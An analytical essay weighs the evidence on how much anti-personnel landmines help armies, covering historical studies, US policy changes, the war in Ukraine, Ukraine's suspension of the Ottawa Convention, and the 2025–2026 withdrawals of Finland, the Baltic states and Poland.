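Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a British combat engineer who had been the UN's senior demining adviser, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 for the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). He found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in determining the outcome, even when armies used them on a massive scale. At best, they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. Minefields delayed attackers but had "never yet stopped a determined advancing enemy", and modern breaching equipment was shortening the delay.

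Blagden also described drawbacks for the army that lays the mines. A troop of 30 men could lay about 50 an hour by hand. They then had to mark the field, watch it and maintain it, and could no longer move freely through it. The US military acknowledged similar drawbacks. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) contains a list, based on a 1999 publication of the Joint Chiefs, that includes the labour, the danger to friendly troops and the enemy's ability to go round a minefield or clear it.

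The ICRC had supported a total ban since February 1994, two years before the study. A panel of officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed Blagden's conclusions, but another panel that the ICRC convened in January 1994 had unanimously concluded that armies had no viable alternative to mines. The ICRC used only open sources for the study and invited readers to send case studies that contradicted it.

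Hardly any single weapon decides a war, and an army might save thousands of lives with mines in a war it would have won or lost anyway. Blagden's finding is compatible with the Dupuy Institute's 3 per cent, since a change of that size would seldom alter who won. Many defence ministries were claiming at the time, usually without offering evidence, that mines were indispensable, and Blagden's finding does count against that claim.

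Supplee (1998), a US Army major at the Naval War College, drew a less reassuring conclusion from much the same history in *Not Without Risk*, finding alternatives to anti-personnel mines but none free of risk. Supplee agreed that defences built on mines had repeatedly failed. The Germans laid about 500,000 mines at El Alamein in 1942, and the British broke through. In Italy, however, the Germans succeeded in using mines and demolitions to slow the Allies during the German withdrawal. On Okinawa the Japanese defence collapsed, but its anti-tank mines accounted for 29 per cent of the US tanks knocked out or immobilised.

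El Alamein is a poor test of anti-personnel mines because most of the mines there were anti-tank mines, which infantry could walk over safely. Jones compares it with the Soviet defence at Kursk in 1943, which had about 1,500 anti-personnel mines per kilometre of front, ten times the density at El Alamein. The deepest German advance at Kursk was only about 35 kilometres. Jones warns that the battles differed in too many other ways to credit the mines with the result, and the Dupuy Institute estimated that anti-personnel mines caused about 4 per cent of German casualties at Kursk.

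The 1991 Gulf War came closest to the conditions in the addendum, with complete American control of the air and mines that aircraft could drop behind the front. US forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the region from a stock of 19 million, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. According to Blagden, Gator mines closed the gaps through which Iraqi troops were withdrawing, but a significant part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, still escaped.

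The auditors asked the Pentagon what the mines had achieved. According to a summary of the report by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, the Pentagon supplied no data showing that they had caused Iraqi casualties, destroyed equipment or restricted movement. The mines may have had little effect, or nobody may have recorded it. The lack of data still casts some doubt on the addendum's estimate that American casualties would double without mines, because a weapon that important should have had some noticeable effect when American forces used it.

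Iraq's mines failed to hold the border, largely because the coalition drove round them. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites the same audit's finding that mines caused 81 US casualties, or 6 per cent of the total, all from Iraqi mines or mines of unknown type. Adding unexploded ordnance, including American submunitions, brings the number to 177, or 13 per cent.

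### The argument over Korea

American governments have usually defended their refusal to join the Ottawa Convention by pointing to Korea. In 1951 US commanders there faced much larger Chinese and North Korean armies that attacked on foot. Supplee records that in May of that year, engineers laid 7,490 anti-personnel mines and only about 100 anti-tank mines in front of one American division. After the armistice, mines became part of the barrier along the demilitarised zone. Shelton and the Secretary of Defense told Congress that US forces needed them to block a North Korean attack.

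Jones agreed, although elsewhere he thought that armies could protect a fixed position almost as well without mines. He argued that the zone is so long that lining it with remote-controlled weapons and sensors would cost too much. Supplee quotes the judgement that armies have rarely challenged long-term mine barriers. That is true of Korea, but North Korea has also faced a large South Korean army and an American promise to fight, so nobody can say how much of the deterrence came from the mines.

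Some American officers disagreed. FCNL reports that Lieutenant General James Hollingsworth, who had commanded US forces in Korea, said in 1997 that the mines' "minimal" usefulness was offset by the trouble they caused for an army that relies on mobility. It also quotes another retired general who knew of no case in Korea, south-east Asia, Panama or the Gulf in which American mines had truly steered an enemy into a trap.

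The Dupuy Institute called the Korean exception a "red herring" in 2001. It believed the US Army kept its old-fashioned mines in Korea mainly so that South Korean troops could use them. Its 3 per cent estimate also came from a Korean-type battle, which should be one of the cases where mines help most.

If the US had joined the treaty, South Korea, which has never joined, could have kept its own mines, but the US could no longer have supplied it with mines. Unlike the cluster munitions treaty, the landmine treaty has no clause on joint operations, so a US general in a joint command with South Korea could have faced legal problems over any plan that relied on Korean minefields.

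The 3 per cent figure also leaves out lost territory. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, so a few days' delay might be worth far more to South Korea than the casualty figures suggest. The critics show fairly convincingly that American soldiers had little need to lay the mines themselves, but not that South Korea could do without them.

### The United States as a holdout

The US has used very few mines since the Gulf War. Its one known use of anti-personnel mines since then was in Afghanistan in 2002, by Special Operations soldiers waiting for a helicopter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This fits the studies, which expected mines to matter least to an army that attacks, moves fast and controls the air. But none of the enemies the US fought in those years could have put it on the defensive for long, so this record is not a test of the case that worried Shelton.

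American landmine policy has changed far more often than American practice. In May 1996 President Clinton ended the use of anti-personnel mines that do not self-destruct, except in Korea. The National Academies quote his administration's later promise to sign the treaty by 2006 if it could find and field suitable alternatives by then. President Bush abandoned that goal in 2004. In 2014 the Obama administration banned production and purchases of anti-personnel mines and limited their use to the Korean Peninsula, according to the Landmine Monitor's *United States*.

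The Trump administration cancelled those limits in January 2020. The White House said the limits could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage", and the Department of Defense cited an internal study from 2018. In answers to questions about the policy, department officials also said that only 6 mines in a million would still be live after their set lifetime. That figure is relevant to the danger to civilians but does not show how many soldiers the mines would save.

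President Biden restored most of the limits in June 2022. Heritage Foundation (2022) analysts objected that the military still valued the mines and that Ukraine was using them against Russia. They asked Congress to stop paying to destroy the stockpile. In November 2024 Biden made an exception by agreeing to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Twelve days later Biden approved a second batch, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

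The second Trump administration went further in a memo of 2 December 2025, in which the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, lifted the geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise mines in major wars or other exceptional circumstances. Commanders must tell the Secretary afterwards but don't need his permission. The military may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

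The interim policy still requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up that disables it if the mechanism fails. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines even if they self-destruct, so the US remains a long way from the treaty, although it has given up mines that stay dangerous for decades.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's memo describes mines as a force multiplier that lets fewer troops hold off a larger enemy, but it does not estimate how much the old limits hampered US forces. Hegseth gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs 45 days to report on gaps in the military's ability to block ground, so the Pentagon lifted the limits before it had the assessment. A permanent policy was due by 2 March 2026, and the interim rules apply until Hegseth signs one. In Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), written a month after that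 deadline, campaigners were still asking him what the policy was.

Photographs and press reports from March 2026 suggested that US aircraft had scattered Gator mines near villages in Iran. If so, it was the first known American use of scattered anti-tank mines in a conflict since 1991. The pictures showed anti-vehicle mines, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found no sign of anti-personnel mines. However, Gator dispensers often hold both kinds, and a state that has joined the landmine ban could not use the mixed load.

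## Did Russia's mines give it an advantage over Ukraine?

Unlike the United States in its recent wars, Ukraine has been mostly on the defensive since February 2022, against an army with the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines. Ukraine ratified the mine ban in 2005, and Russia never joined it. If keeping the ban puts a state at a disadvantage on the battlefield, that disadvantage should be visible in this war.

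Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The ministry could mean that Russian mines hurt Ukraine, which nobody disputes, or that Ukraine is hurt by having too few of its own. Only a shortage of Ukrainian mines would be a disadvantage of being bound by the mine ban treaty when Russia is not, because Russia would have laid its minefields whether or not Ukraine had signed it.

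### The counteroffensive of 2023

In the summer and autumn of 2022 Ukraine took back more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. General Sergei Surovikin, who took command of the Russian forces that autumn, ordered them to fortify the territory they still held. They built a line more than 800 kilometres long, with several layers of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields, according to a brief by Théa Delval and Luca Rogers for ICDS, a defence think tank in Tallinn. Troops who stopped at a minefield, or bunched up to go round it, were easier targets for artillery, aircraft and drones.

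Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, studied these defences through fieldwork in Ukraine. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), they reported that Russian engineers mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and often gave the anti-personnel mines several kinds of trigger to make them harder to clear. In *Stormbreak* (2023), written during the Ukrainian offensive, they found that the Russians had deepened their minefields from the 120 metres in their doctrine to as much as 500. Armies often cross a minefield by firing a rocket that drags a line of explosives over it, then detonating the line to clear a lane roughly 100 metres long. Crossing 120 metres takes two of these charges, while crossing 500 takes five, fired one after another in the same lane as the defenders watch.

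Ukraine attacked in June 2023, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov and cut the Russian army in two. By November it had advanced about 17 kilometres. That month General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, listed breaching minefields as one of five problems his army had to solve to end the deadlock. The others were air power, the artillery duel, electronic warfare and a shortage of reserves. Delval and Rogers conclude that the Russian line played "a significant role in blunting the Ukrainian counteroffensive". That seems right, but they are judging the whole line, and mines were one part of it. Zaluzhnyi's other four problems would have remained without them.

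The counteroffensive is also the wrong battle for measuring how much the treaty hurt Ukraine, because Ukraine was attacking, and more anti-personnel mines of its own would not have got its brigades through the Russian ones. Battles in which Ukraine was defending are a better test. In Avdiivka, which Russia captured in February 2024, squads of Russian infantry would rush the Ukrainian line to seize a row of trees or a building, and the survivors would dig in and wait for reinforcements. Anti-personnel mines ought to help most against this kind of attack, because a squad on foot doesn't set off an anti-tank mine. Nobody appears to have estimated how much ground or how many soldiers Ukraine would have saved there with more anti-personnel mines.

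### Two kinds of mine in one field

Ukraine may lawfully lay as many anti-vehicle mines as it can get, and the United States was supplying them long before it sent any anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines probably accounted for most of the effect of the minefields that stopped Ukrainian armour in 2023. The treaty bans anti-personnel mines, so a state that keeps it loses the protection they give to anti-vehicle mines and the obstacle they present to infantry.

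After its armoured columns stalled, Ukraine sent small groups forward on foot, with engineers clearing paths by hand. Anti-personnel mines with unfamiliar triggers slow that work. The RUSI fieldwork is therefore some evidence that anti-personnel mines helped Russia, but it does not measure how much.

Delval and Rogers write that the war shows the "continuing military utility" of anti-personnel mines, but their evidence comes from minefields that also contained anti-vehicle mines, so it does not separate the effects of the two. They explain that their tactical discussion covers landmines in general and that only their legal analysis is specific to anti-personnel mines, the banned kind. They also mention the fear that mines cause, which among soldiers on foot is probably due partly to anti-personnel mines.

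### The Red Cross finding

Tollefsen and Evans, who head two units at the ICRC, took the opposite view in November 2025. They wrote that analyses of the war's first 1,000 days offered "no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines have delivered measurable military advantage". They attributed these analyses to the Russian Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, but gave no reference for either.

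The Norwegian study is almost certainly *Erfaringer fra krigen i Ukraina* (Diesen, Karlsen and colleagues, 2024), which covers a thousand days of the war. Its lead author, Sverre Diesen, is a former head of the Norwegian armed forces. He and his colleagues examined which lessons from Ukraine would apply to other wars, particularly one involving Norway. They used only unclassified material, including military journals, podcasts and social media, and gave most weight to lessons that several sources supported.

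Diesen and colleagues give an account of land mines close to the Estonian one. They write that minefields, obstacles and other fieldworks, together with the zones in which each side can hit the other, have made it difficult to advance more than a few metres at a time. They also name mines, along with anti-tank weapons, artillery and drones, as important means of stopping armoured units. Neither passage divides the mines by type. They did not set out to measure what anti-personnel mines achieve, and their study has a section on sea mines but none on land mines.

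The ICRC's sentence is therefore accurate but weak. A study that did not try to separate the two kinds of mine could hardly have found significant evidence about one of them, in either direction. Tollefsen and Evans partly concede this when they note that reports on the war rarely distinguish anti-vehicle from anti-personnel mines, which is a reason to doubt the claims of both camps.

The Russian analysis is harder to identify. An annex to the Norwegian study contains extracts from a foreword that Yuri Baluyevsky, a retired chief of the Russian General Staff, wrote for a Russian book about modern war. If Tollefsen and Evans meant this foreword, their source is one former general and not an assessment by the ministry.

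Their broader case does not depend on these two sources. They repeat the ICRC's points about sensors and drones, faster clearing and the danger to the army that lays the mines, and add that mines are no longer cheap. Newer anti-vehicle mines, such as a German type that fires from beside the road, also do not need anti-personnel mines to guard them. As an example of the danger to one's own troops, they cite an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in Vietnam that killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, roughly a tenth of all Australian casualties in that war.

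The point about faster clearing fits Ukraine poorly, since the defenders there responded by making their minefields four times as deep. The point about cost is also weak. Tollefsen and Evans compare commercial surveillance systems, at about $2,000, with an American artillery shell that scatters anti-personnel mines. The shell cost $4,490 in 1985, or about $13,500 in 2025 money, but it holds 36 mines, so each mine costs about $375. Other mines are much cheaper. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the international campaign against mines and cluster munitions (ICBL-CMC), cites a March 2024 video advertising anti-personnel mines at 100 hryvnia each, about $2.50, for orders of a thousand.

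Tollefsen and Evans make a stronger argument about the cost of clearing the mines afterwards. Most of the mines in this war lie in Ukraine, so Ukraine will have to clear both armies' mines from its own land. About 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, may be contaminated.

### Have drones replaced mines?

The best argument that Ukraine could have done without anti-personnel mines is that drones now cause most casualties. In 2024, Diesen and colleagues cited estimates that artillery had caused about 80 per cent of losses on both sides. Tollefsen and Evans cite a *Foreign Affairs* article of August 2025 that attributes 80 per cent of troop casualties, and up to 90 per cent of destroyed armour, to drones. The figures are rough, but by the later ones, mines, shells, bombs and bullets together caused only a fifth of troop casualties.

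According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI and NATO publish analyses on Russian warfare*, studies by the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the NATO Defense College both identify the "transparent battlefield", where drones and satellites have made it impossible to hide a concentration of troops, as the most important driver of change. Armies used to mine the ground they could not watch, and much less ground is now unwatched.

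Counting casualties understates what mines do, however, because much of their value is in stopping an enemy so that other weapons can hit him. According to a September 2024 social media post cited by ICBL-CMC, a Russian drone dropped 26 small anti-personnel mines on a Ukrainian road near dusk. A truck ran over them that night and lost its tyres, the crew abandoned it, and the next day a drone bombed it. Anyone counting destroyed vehicles would attribute the truck's loss to drones and leave out the mines, which can take off a foot but can't destroy a vehicle of that size.

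Drones have also made mines easier to use. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Russian troops have modified commercial quadcopters to scatter anti-personnel mines in and around Kherson, where the mines have killed and injured civilians. Ukrainian units drop mines on Russian trenches. In the 1990s the Dupuy Institute believed that only the United States could lay minefields almost instantly far behind the front. A drone crew can now lay a small minefield in an evening and replace it the next night if the enemy clears it.

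Drones have weaknesses as a substitute for mines. Diesen and colleagues cite reports that Russian jamming sent American drones off course and that Ukraine was using up about 10,000 drones a month. They expect the contest between drones and countermeasures to continue and think it is too early to predict the outcome. A pressure mine has no radio link to jam and needs no operator, so it should keep working when drones can't fly.

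The two armies' behaviour suggests that drones have taken over much of the mine's role, but not all of it. Both armies have more experience with drones than any other, and both still lay anti-personnel mines. Ukrainian soldiers go on building and dropping them even though the treaty forbids them, they sour relations with governments that support it, and Ukraine's own farmers will have to live with them. The soldiers presumably think the mines work, though that doesn't prove they do.

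### How far Ukraine kept the ban

Ukraine was in breach of the Mine Ban Treaty long before the invasion, because it never finished destroying the stockpile it inherited from the Soviet Union. It got rid of more than 3.4 million anti-personnel mines between 1999 and 2020, but last reported still having close to 3.4 million. If Ukraine had met its June 2010 deadline, it would have had almost none when Russia invaded in 2022.

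The earliest well-documented use was around Izium, a city in the Kharkiv region that Russia held from April to September 2022. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people there and concluded that Ukrainian rockets had scattered small PFM "petal" blast mines near Russian military positions, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Each rocket carries 312 mines. A UN commission of inquiry also found it likely that Ukrainian forces had used them. Ukraine promised to investigate, and in June 2024 and June 2025 it told the other treaty members that it was complying with its obligations.

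By then, evidence of Ukrainian use was growing. ICBL-CMC collected videos and social media posts from 2024 and 2025, many by Ukrainian soldiers, that showed or discussed anti-personnel mines. One unit used drones to mine the approaches to its position against Russian infiltrators, the kind of attack Ukraine faced at Avdiivka. Other soldiers described home-made mines with names such as "ginger cookies". ICBL-CMC could not confirm where the mines landed and calls the scale of Ukrainian use unclear.

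The United States added to the supply with the two batches that Biden approved in late 2024, though his administration did not disclose the types or numbers. In January 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted pictures of American artillery shells of a type that scatters 36 mines each, and Russian channels later showed the mines on the ground, reportedly in the Kursk and Kharkiv regions. The transfers contradicted the administration's 2022 promise not to help anybody outside Korea break the Ottawa Convention, and Ukraine broke the treaty by accepting them. Stohl, of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks the transfers also undermined the treaty and may have encouraged the European withdrawals.

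Ukraine is a poor test of how much keeping the mine ban weakens an army, because it has used anti-personnel mines itself. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines*, a survey of mine clearance around the world, reports that Russia has used them "on a far greater scale". Ukraine's losses alone can't show how useful the mines are. If they are very useful, Ukraine would have done worse by obeying the treaty, and its record since 2022 understates the disadvantage of keeping the ban. If they are of little use, it broke the treaty for little gain.

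The front hardly moved for most of the period from 2014 to 2022, so it would be difficult to trace any ground lost or held then to mines. Those years might otherwise have been a clearer test than the later ones. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, while the reports of Ukrainian use that ICBL-CMC lists begin only in 2022.

The treaty did limit Ukraine's arsenal in some ways. Ukraine destroyed its stock of PMN-2s, a pressure mine that soldiers bury by hand, in 2003. In 2018 it destroyed its POM-2s, which are scattered by aircraft or rockets and throw out tripwires when they land. In a May 2025 video, a Ukrainian soldier described a mine called the K2, which is derived from the POM-2, is dropped from a drone and deploys four tripwires. Ukraine was making it in a workshop. The mines Ukraine destroyed were Soviet designs and some may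 have deteriorated by 2022, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. Still, a state outside the treaty could have kept them or built a factory in peacetime, instead of improvising during a war.

### The suspension

In the summer of 2025 Ukraine stopped claiming to comply with the treaty. The foreign ministry announced the change on 29 June, a law followed in mid-July, and Ukraine notified the UN that it had suspended the treaty from 18 July. The war kept Ukraine from withdrawing, so it tried to get the same result by suspending the treaty, intending to return to it afterwards.

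Ukraine based its case on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties. The article lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, if the change has radically transformed its obligations. Ukraine said the change was Russia's invasion. When it signed the mine ban, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it.

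ICBL-CMC, drawing on work by Human Rights Watch, objects to Ukraine's case for suspending the mine ban. The states that wrote the treaty plainly had war in mind, since they barred members from leaving during one, so an invasion cannot be a circumstance that nobody foresaw. ICBL-CMC also says that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during an armed conflict. That is less convincing, since Article 73 only leaves open the questions that an outbreak of hostilities raises for a treaty. Delval and Rogers, who are much more sympathetic to Ukraine's position, think that international law may allow states to suspend treaties like this one in principle, but they too find Ukraine's arguments difficult to sustain.

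Other members have formally objected. Switzerland's government decided to do so on 15 October 2025, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). At their annual meeting in December, the treaty's members rejected the suspension and called on Ukraine to "further engage" with them. Mine Action Review describes Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of mines as the most serious violations in the treaty's history, and recommends that Ukraine prosecute those responsible.

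None of this has stopped Ukraine. To take Ukraine to court, a member would first have to establish that every party has a legal interest in the others' compliance, even when a breach does not harm that party. By August 2026 Ukraine had not submitted a notice of withdrawal.

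## Why did five countries leave the landmine ban?

Unlike Ukraine, five other countries near Russia were free to leave the Ottawa Convention, and did. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of December 2025, Finland left on 10 January 2026, and Poland left on 20 February. The remaining members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting in December 2025. According to Abramson, New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

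All five had belonged to the treaty for at least 13 years, so their governments ought to know better than most how it affected their defences. Their exits could mean that the ban had weakened them from the day they joined, that it did little harm until Russia became more dangerous, or that the governments mainly wanted to send a message. Finland is the best case for telling these explanations apart because it published much of its reasoning and had spent heavily on replacing its mines.

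### Finland gives up a million mines

Finland said in December 1997 that it aimed to join the treaty by 2006, but in 2004 it postponed the date to 2012, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Finland Mine Ban Policy* (2019). The delay followed a disagreement inside the government. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the bill to leave the treaty, describes a working group of officials and officers that studied the question in 2003. The group found that mines suited Finland's terrain and its army of conscripts and reservists, but that they would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale invasion. It could not agree on recommendations, so the defence and foreign ministries submitted separate opinions. The Defence Forces did not recommend giving up mines.

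Finland had 1,029,763 antipersonnel mines: about 800,000 small blast mines and 230,000 stake mines, which throw fragments. Between 2012 and August 2015, it destroyed all but about 16,000, which it kept for training. The foreign ministry had estimated that this would cost €220,000, or about 22 cents a mine.

Replacing the mines cost far more. Finland's Defence Forces began preparing in 2004, tested alternatives in 2007 and 2008, and started buying in 2009, according to defence minister Antti Kaikkonen in the Finnish Government's written answer to a member of parliament, *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen jalkaväkimiinat kieltävän Ottawan sopimuksen vaikutuksesta Suomen puolustuskykyyn* (2019). They received an extra €200 million for 2009 to 2016, which paid for small drones, night-vision equipment, modern anti-tank mines, charges that make anti-tank mines harder to clear, and directional charges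 that a soldier fires by remote control. They spent another €104 million of their own budget on heavy rocket launchers, which can also scatter mines at long range.

Finland had close to ideal conditions for replacing its anti-personnel mines, with eight years' notice before it joined the ban and money set aside for the purpose. Kaikkonen told Parliament that the purchases had increased the military's overall capability. In March 2021 the commander of the Defence Forces, General Timo Kivinen, said that anti-personnel mines were not a current issue for them.

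### The Defence Forces give two answers

Four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland's Parliament was considering a citizens' initiative to leave the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in *Jalkaväkimiinakiellosta irtautuminen ja jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron salliminen* (2022) that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical or necessary capability.

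Finland's blast mines were meant to stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. Russian forces, however, mostly clear minefields with tank-mounted rollers and ploughs or with explosive charges, and anti-personnel mines have almost no effect against those methods. The mines would slow and frighten Russian soldiers a good deal only where they cleared by hand. Directional charges had replaced the stake mines and were several times as destructive. Finland also still had several hundred thousand anti-tank mines.

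The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee repeated the military's assessment in *Utlåtande FsUU 17/2022 rd* (2022), which it adopted in February 2023, but added that no existing system fully replaced anti-personnel mines, particularly as a deterrent. It also described obstacles to bringing them back. Conscripts had not trained with them for years, and rebuilding the skill would take several more. Finnish companies could make the mines but did not want to, because they feared for their reputations and expected banks to refuse them credit.

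The committee's chairman, Antti Häkkänen, later became defence minister. In the summer of 2024 the ministry ordered a new study, and this time the Defence Forces concluded that mines would be a needed addition. According to The Barents Observer's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*, they found that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be simple enough for conscripts to use. The full study is secret, but the Ministry of Defence published a memorandum on the parts that are not, and the bill summarises it. Neither the bill nor the public statements give a figure for the casualties mines would prevent.

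In the bill, the government says that the Defence Forces unequivocally recognised the benefits of mines when Finland was preparing to join the ban and again in 2024 and 2025. This account leaves out the years in between, when the Defence Forces told Parliament something rather different.

The war gave them one good reason to change their minds. The 2022 statement assumed an enemy who breaks through minefields with armoured vehicles. By 2025 the government was describing an enemy who sends in large numbers of infantry when a fast armoured attack fails, as Russia had done in Ukraine. The banned mines help most against attackers on foot.

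The question had also changed. In 2022 the Defence Forces wrote about whether mines were necessary, and in 2024 the ministry asked how anti-infantry weapons could supplement what the forces already had. Mines can be useful without being necessary, so the two answers contradict each other less than they seem to. But neither is an independent estimate, since the first fitted a government policy of staying in the treaty and the second went to a minister who was reconsidering it.

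### What complying cost Finland

Finland's spending is one of the few costs of the ban that can be counted:

| Item | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, anti-tank mines, directional charges, night vision and other replacements | 2009–2016 | €200 million |
| Heavy rocket launchers | Same programme | €104 million |
| Destroying the old mines | 2012–2015 | About €0.2 million |
| One million new mines | Planned, from 2028 | About €100 million |

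The total is about €400 million, but the treaty cost Finland less than that. The defence committee said in 2023 that Finland would have developed the replacement capabilities anyway and that the extra €200 million let it do so sooner. Finland got useful equipment for its money, though the equipment will wear out and need replacing. Staying out of the treaty and keeping a million modern mines would also have cost money. Finland had bought no mines since the early 1970s, so it might have needed new ones by now.

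The delay in getting new mines is harder to dismiss. When Finland's exit took effect in January 2026, the Defence Forces hoped to have the first ones during 2027, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. Until then, soldiers would train with directional charges already in service. By October the target had slipped. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the military wanted a million mines from Finnish manufacturers, with production starting in 2028. About half a dozen companies could make them, but none had a contract.

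Finland's government decided to leave in April 2025, so the wait for new mines will be two years under the January plan and about three under the October one. The treaty's notice period accounts for only six months of that wait. Finland destroyed the last of its stock in August 2015, so it will have gone about 13 years without anti-personnel mines for combat. A country that had never joined and kept an old stockpile would have had some throughout.

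People would die because of the gap only if Russia attacked during it, and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said in April 2025 that Finland faced no immediate military threat. Finland could probably also develop mines faster in an emergency. *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025), from the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee, reports that members were told testing and approval take up most of the time in developing a mine, and a government at war could cut both short. Ukrainian soldiers make mines in workshops. Three years is therefore a fair estimate of the delay in peacetime but probably too long for wartime.

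### The case that Finland gained little

SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace and security think tank, told the government that leaving the ban would do "significantly more harm than good". It argued that Finland had replaced its mines so well that many people thought its military was more capable after joining the ban than before. Drones that loiter over a target can do much the same job as a mine, with a person controlling the explosion. SaferGlobe also doubted that fear of mines would slow an army as careless of its soldiers' lives as Russia's.

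The claim about capability is probably true, since the defence minister said much the same in 2019, but the military might have been stronger still if it had also had a million mines. According to the bill, the €200 million could not buy a weapon that works without anybody firing it, keeps an area closed for a long time, frightens soldiers and slows everything the enemy does.

The point about fear is weak too. Russian generals may accept heavy losses, but the soldiers who have to cross the minefield still have reason to hesitate, and even if they don't, clearing a path takes time.

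SaferGlobe's argument about modern mines is stronger. Finnish politicians have talked about remote-controlled mines that can recognise targets, partly to answer the humanitarian objections. But the treaty already allows mines that a soldier has to fire. The safer Finland makes its new mines in this way, the less it gains from having left the treaty. Simple pressure mines would add the most to what the permitted weapons can do, but they also do the most harm to civilians.

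SaferGlobe also warned that Finland would fall out of step with its allies, and this has started to happen with Sweden, which leads the multinational NATO force planned for Finland. The defence committee reported in June 2025 that the two countries could resolve any legal problem. However, a study by FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, found that Sweden's strict reading of the treaty prevents its forces from planning or operating alongside Finnish anti-personnel mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (November 2026).

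The heads of the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish Red Cross societies, writing on the ICRC's blog in 2026, think allies can manage such differences. Armies with different legal obligations often fight together, using advance planning and "red card holders", officers who can keep their own country's forces out of an operation. That may work in Finland too. But a Swedish brigade that has to stay away from some Finnish defences is worth less to Finland, and estimates of what mines would add should subtract that loss.

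### The Baltic states and Poland

Military commanders in the Baltic states had been even less enthusiastic than Finland's. Ivanova (2026) reports in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall* that Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in 2024. Their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines" and that watching minefields in peacetime would take too many people. Estonian officers said the country could defend itself without leaving. Late in 2024, in a commentary in the newspaper *Postimees* titled *Anti-personnel landmines in Estonia*, Oidsalu called the data on the mines' effectiveness "not particularly encouraging", though he thought modern ones might be necessary in some situations.

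On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" and said withdrawal would send a "clear message" about their readiness to defend their territory, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025). Poland's defence minister said the country could not be put in a "straitjacket". In these statements, the ministers did not claim that the ban had already weakened their armies.

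The commanders and the ministers had somewhat different uses of mines in mind. The Latvian commander's complaint about staffing applies to minefields laid along a border in peacetime. Finland plans to store its mines until a war, and Polish officials say they would lay theirs only in response to a real threat. Storing mines takes far fewer people. The commander's belief that other weapons work better is a stronger objection, because money spent on mines can't be spent on those weapons.

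The countries' fortification plans also suggest that anti-personnel mines were not essential to their defences. The three Baltic states agreed in January 2024 to build the Baltic Defence Line, a chain of bunkers, ditches and other obstacles near their borders with Russia and Belarus. Poland announced a similar programme, East Shield, that May. All four were still bound by the ban, so they must have thought the defences were worth building without the mines.

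The countries have acted differently since leaving. Ivanova reports that Poland planned to make between several hundred thousand and a million mines as part of East Shield. Lithuania planned to start production in 2026, both for itself and for Ukraine. Latvia had reported no plans to make or buy any. If Latvia acquires none, leaving will have given it the legal right to have mines and sent a message to Moscow, but will not have added to its weapons.

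### Neighbours of Russia that stayed

Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaty. In 2025 its foreign minister urged the others to reconsider, saying that landmines "have no place in modern warfare". But Norway's experience is little evidence of how the ban affects Finland's defence, because Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is 1,340 kilometres long. The Nordic Red Cross leaders also say that deep snow and ice make mines less effective. This helps explain Norway's choice, but Finland has hard winters too, and its government thinks its rough terrain, few roads and sparse population make mines more useful.

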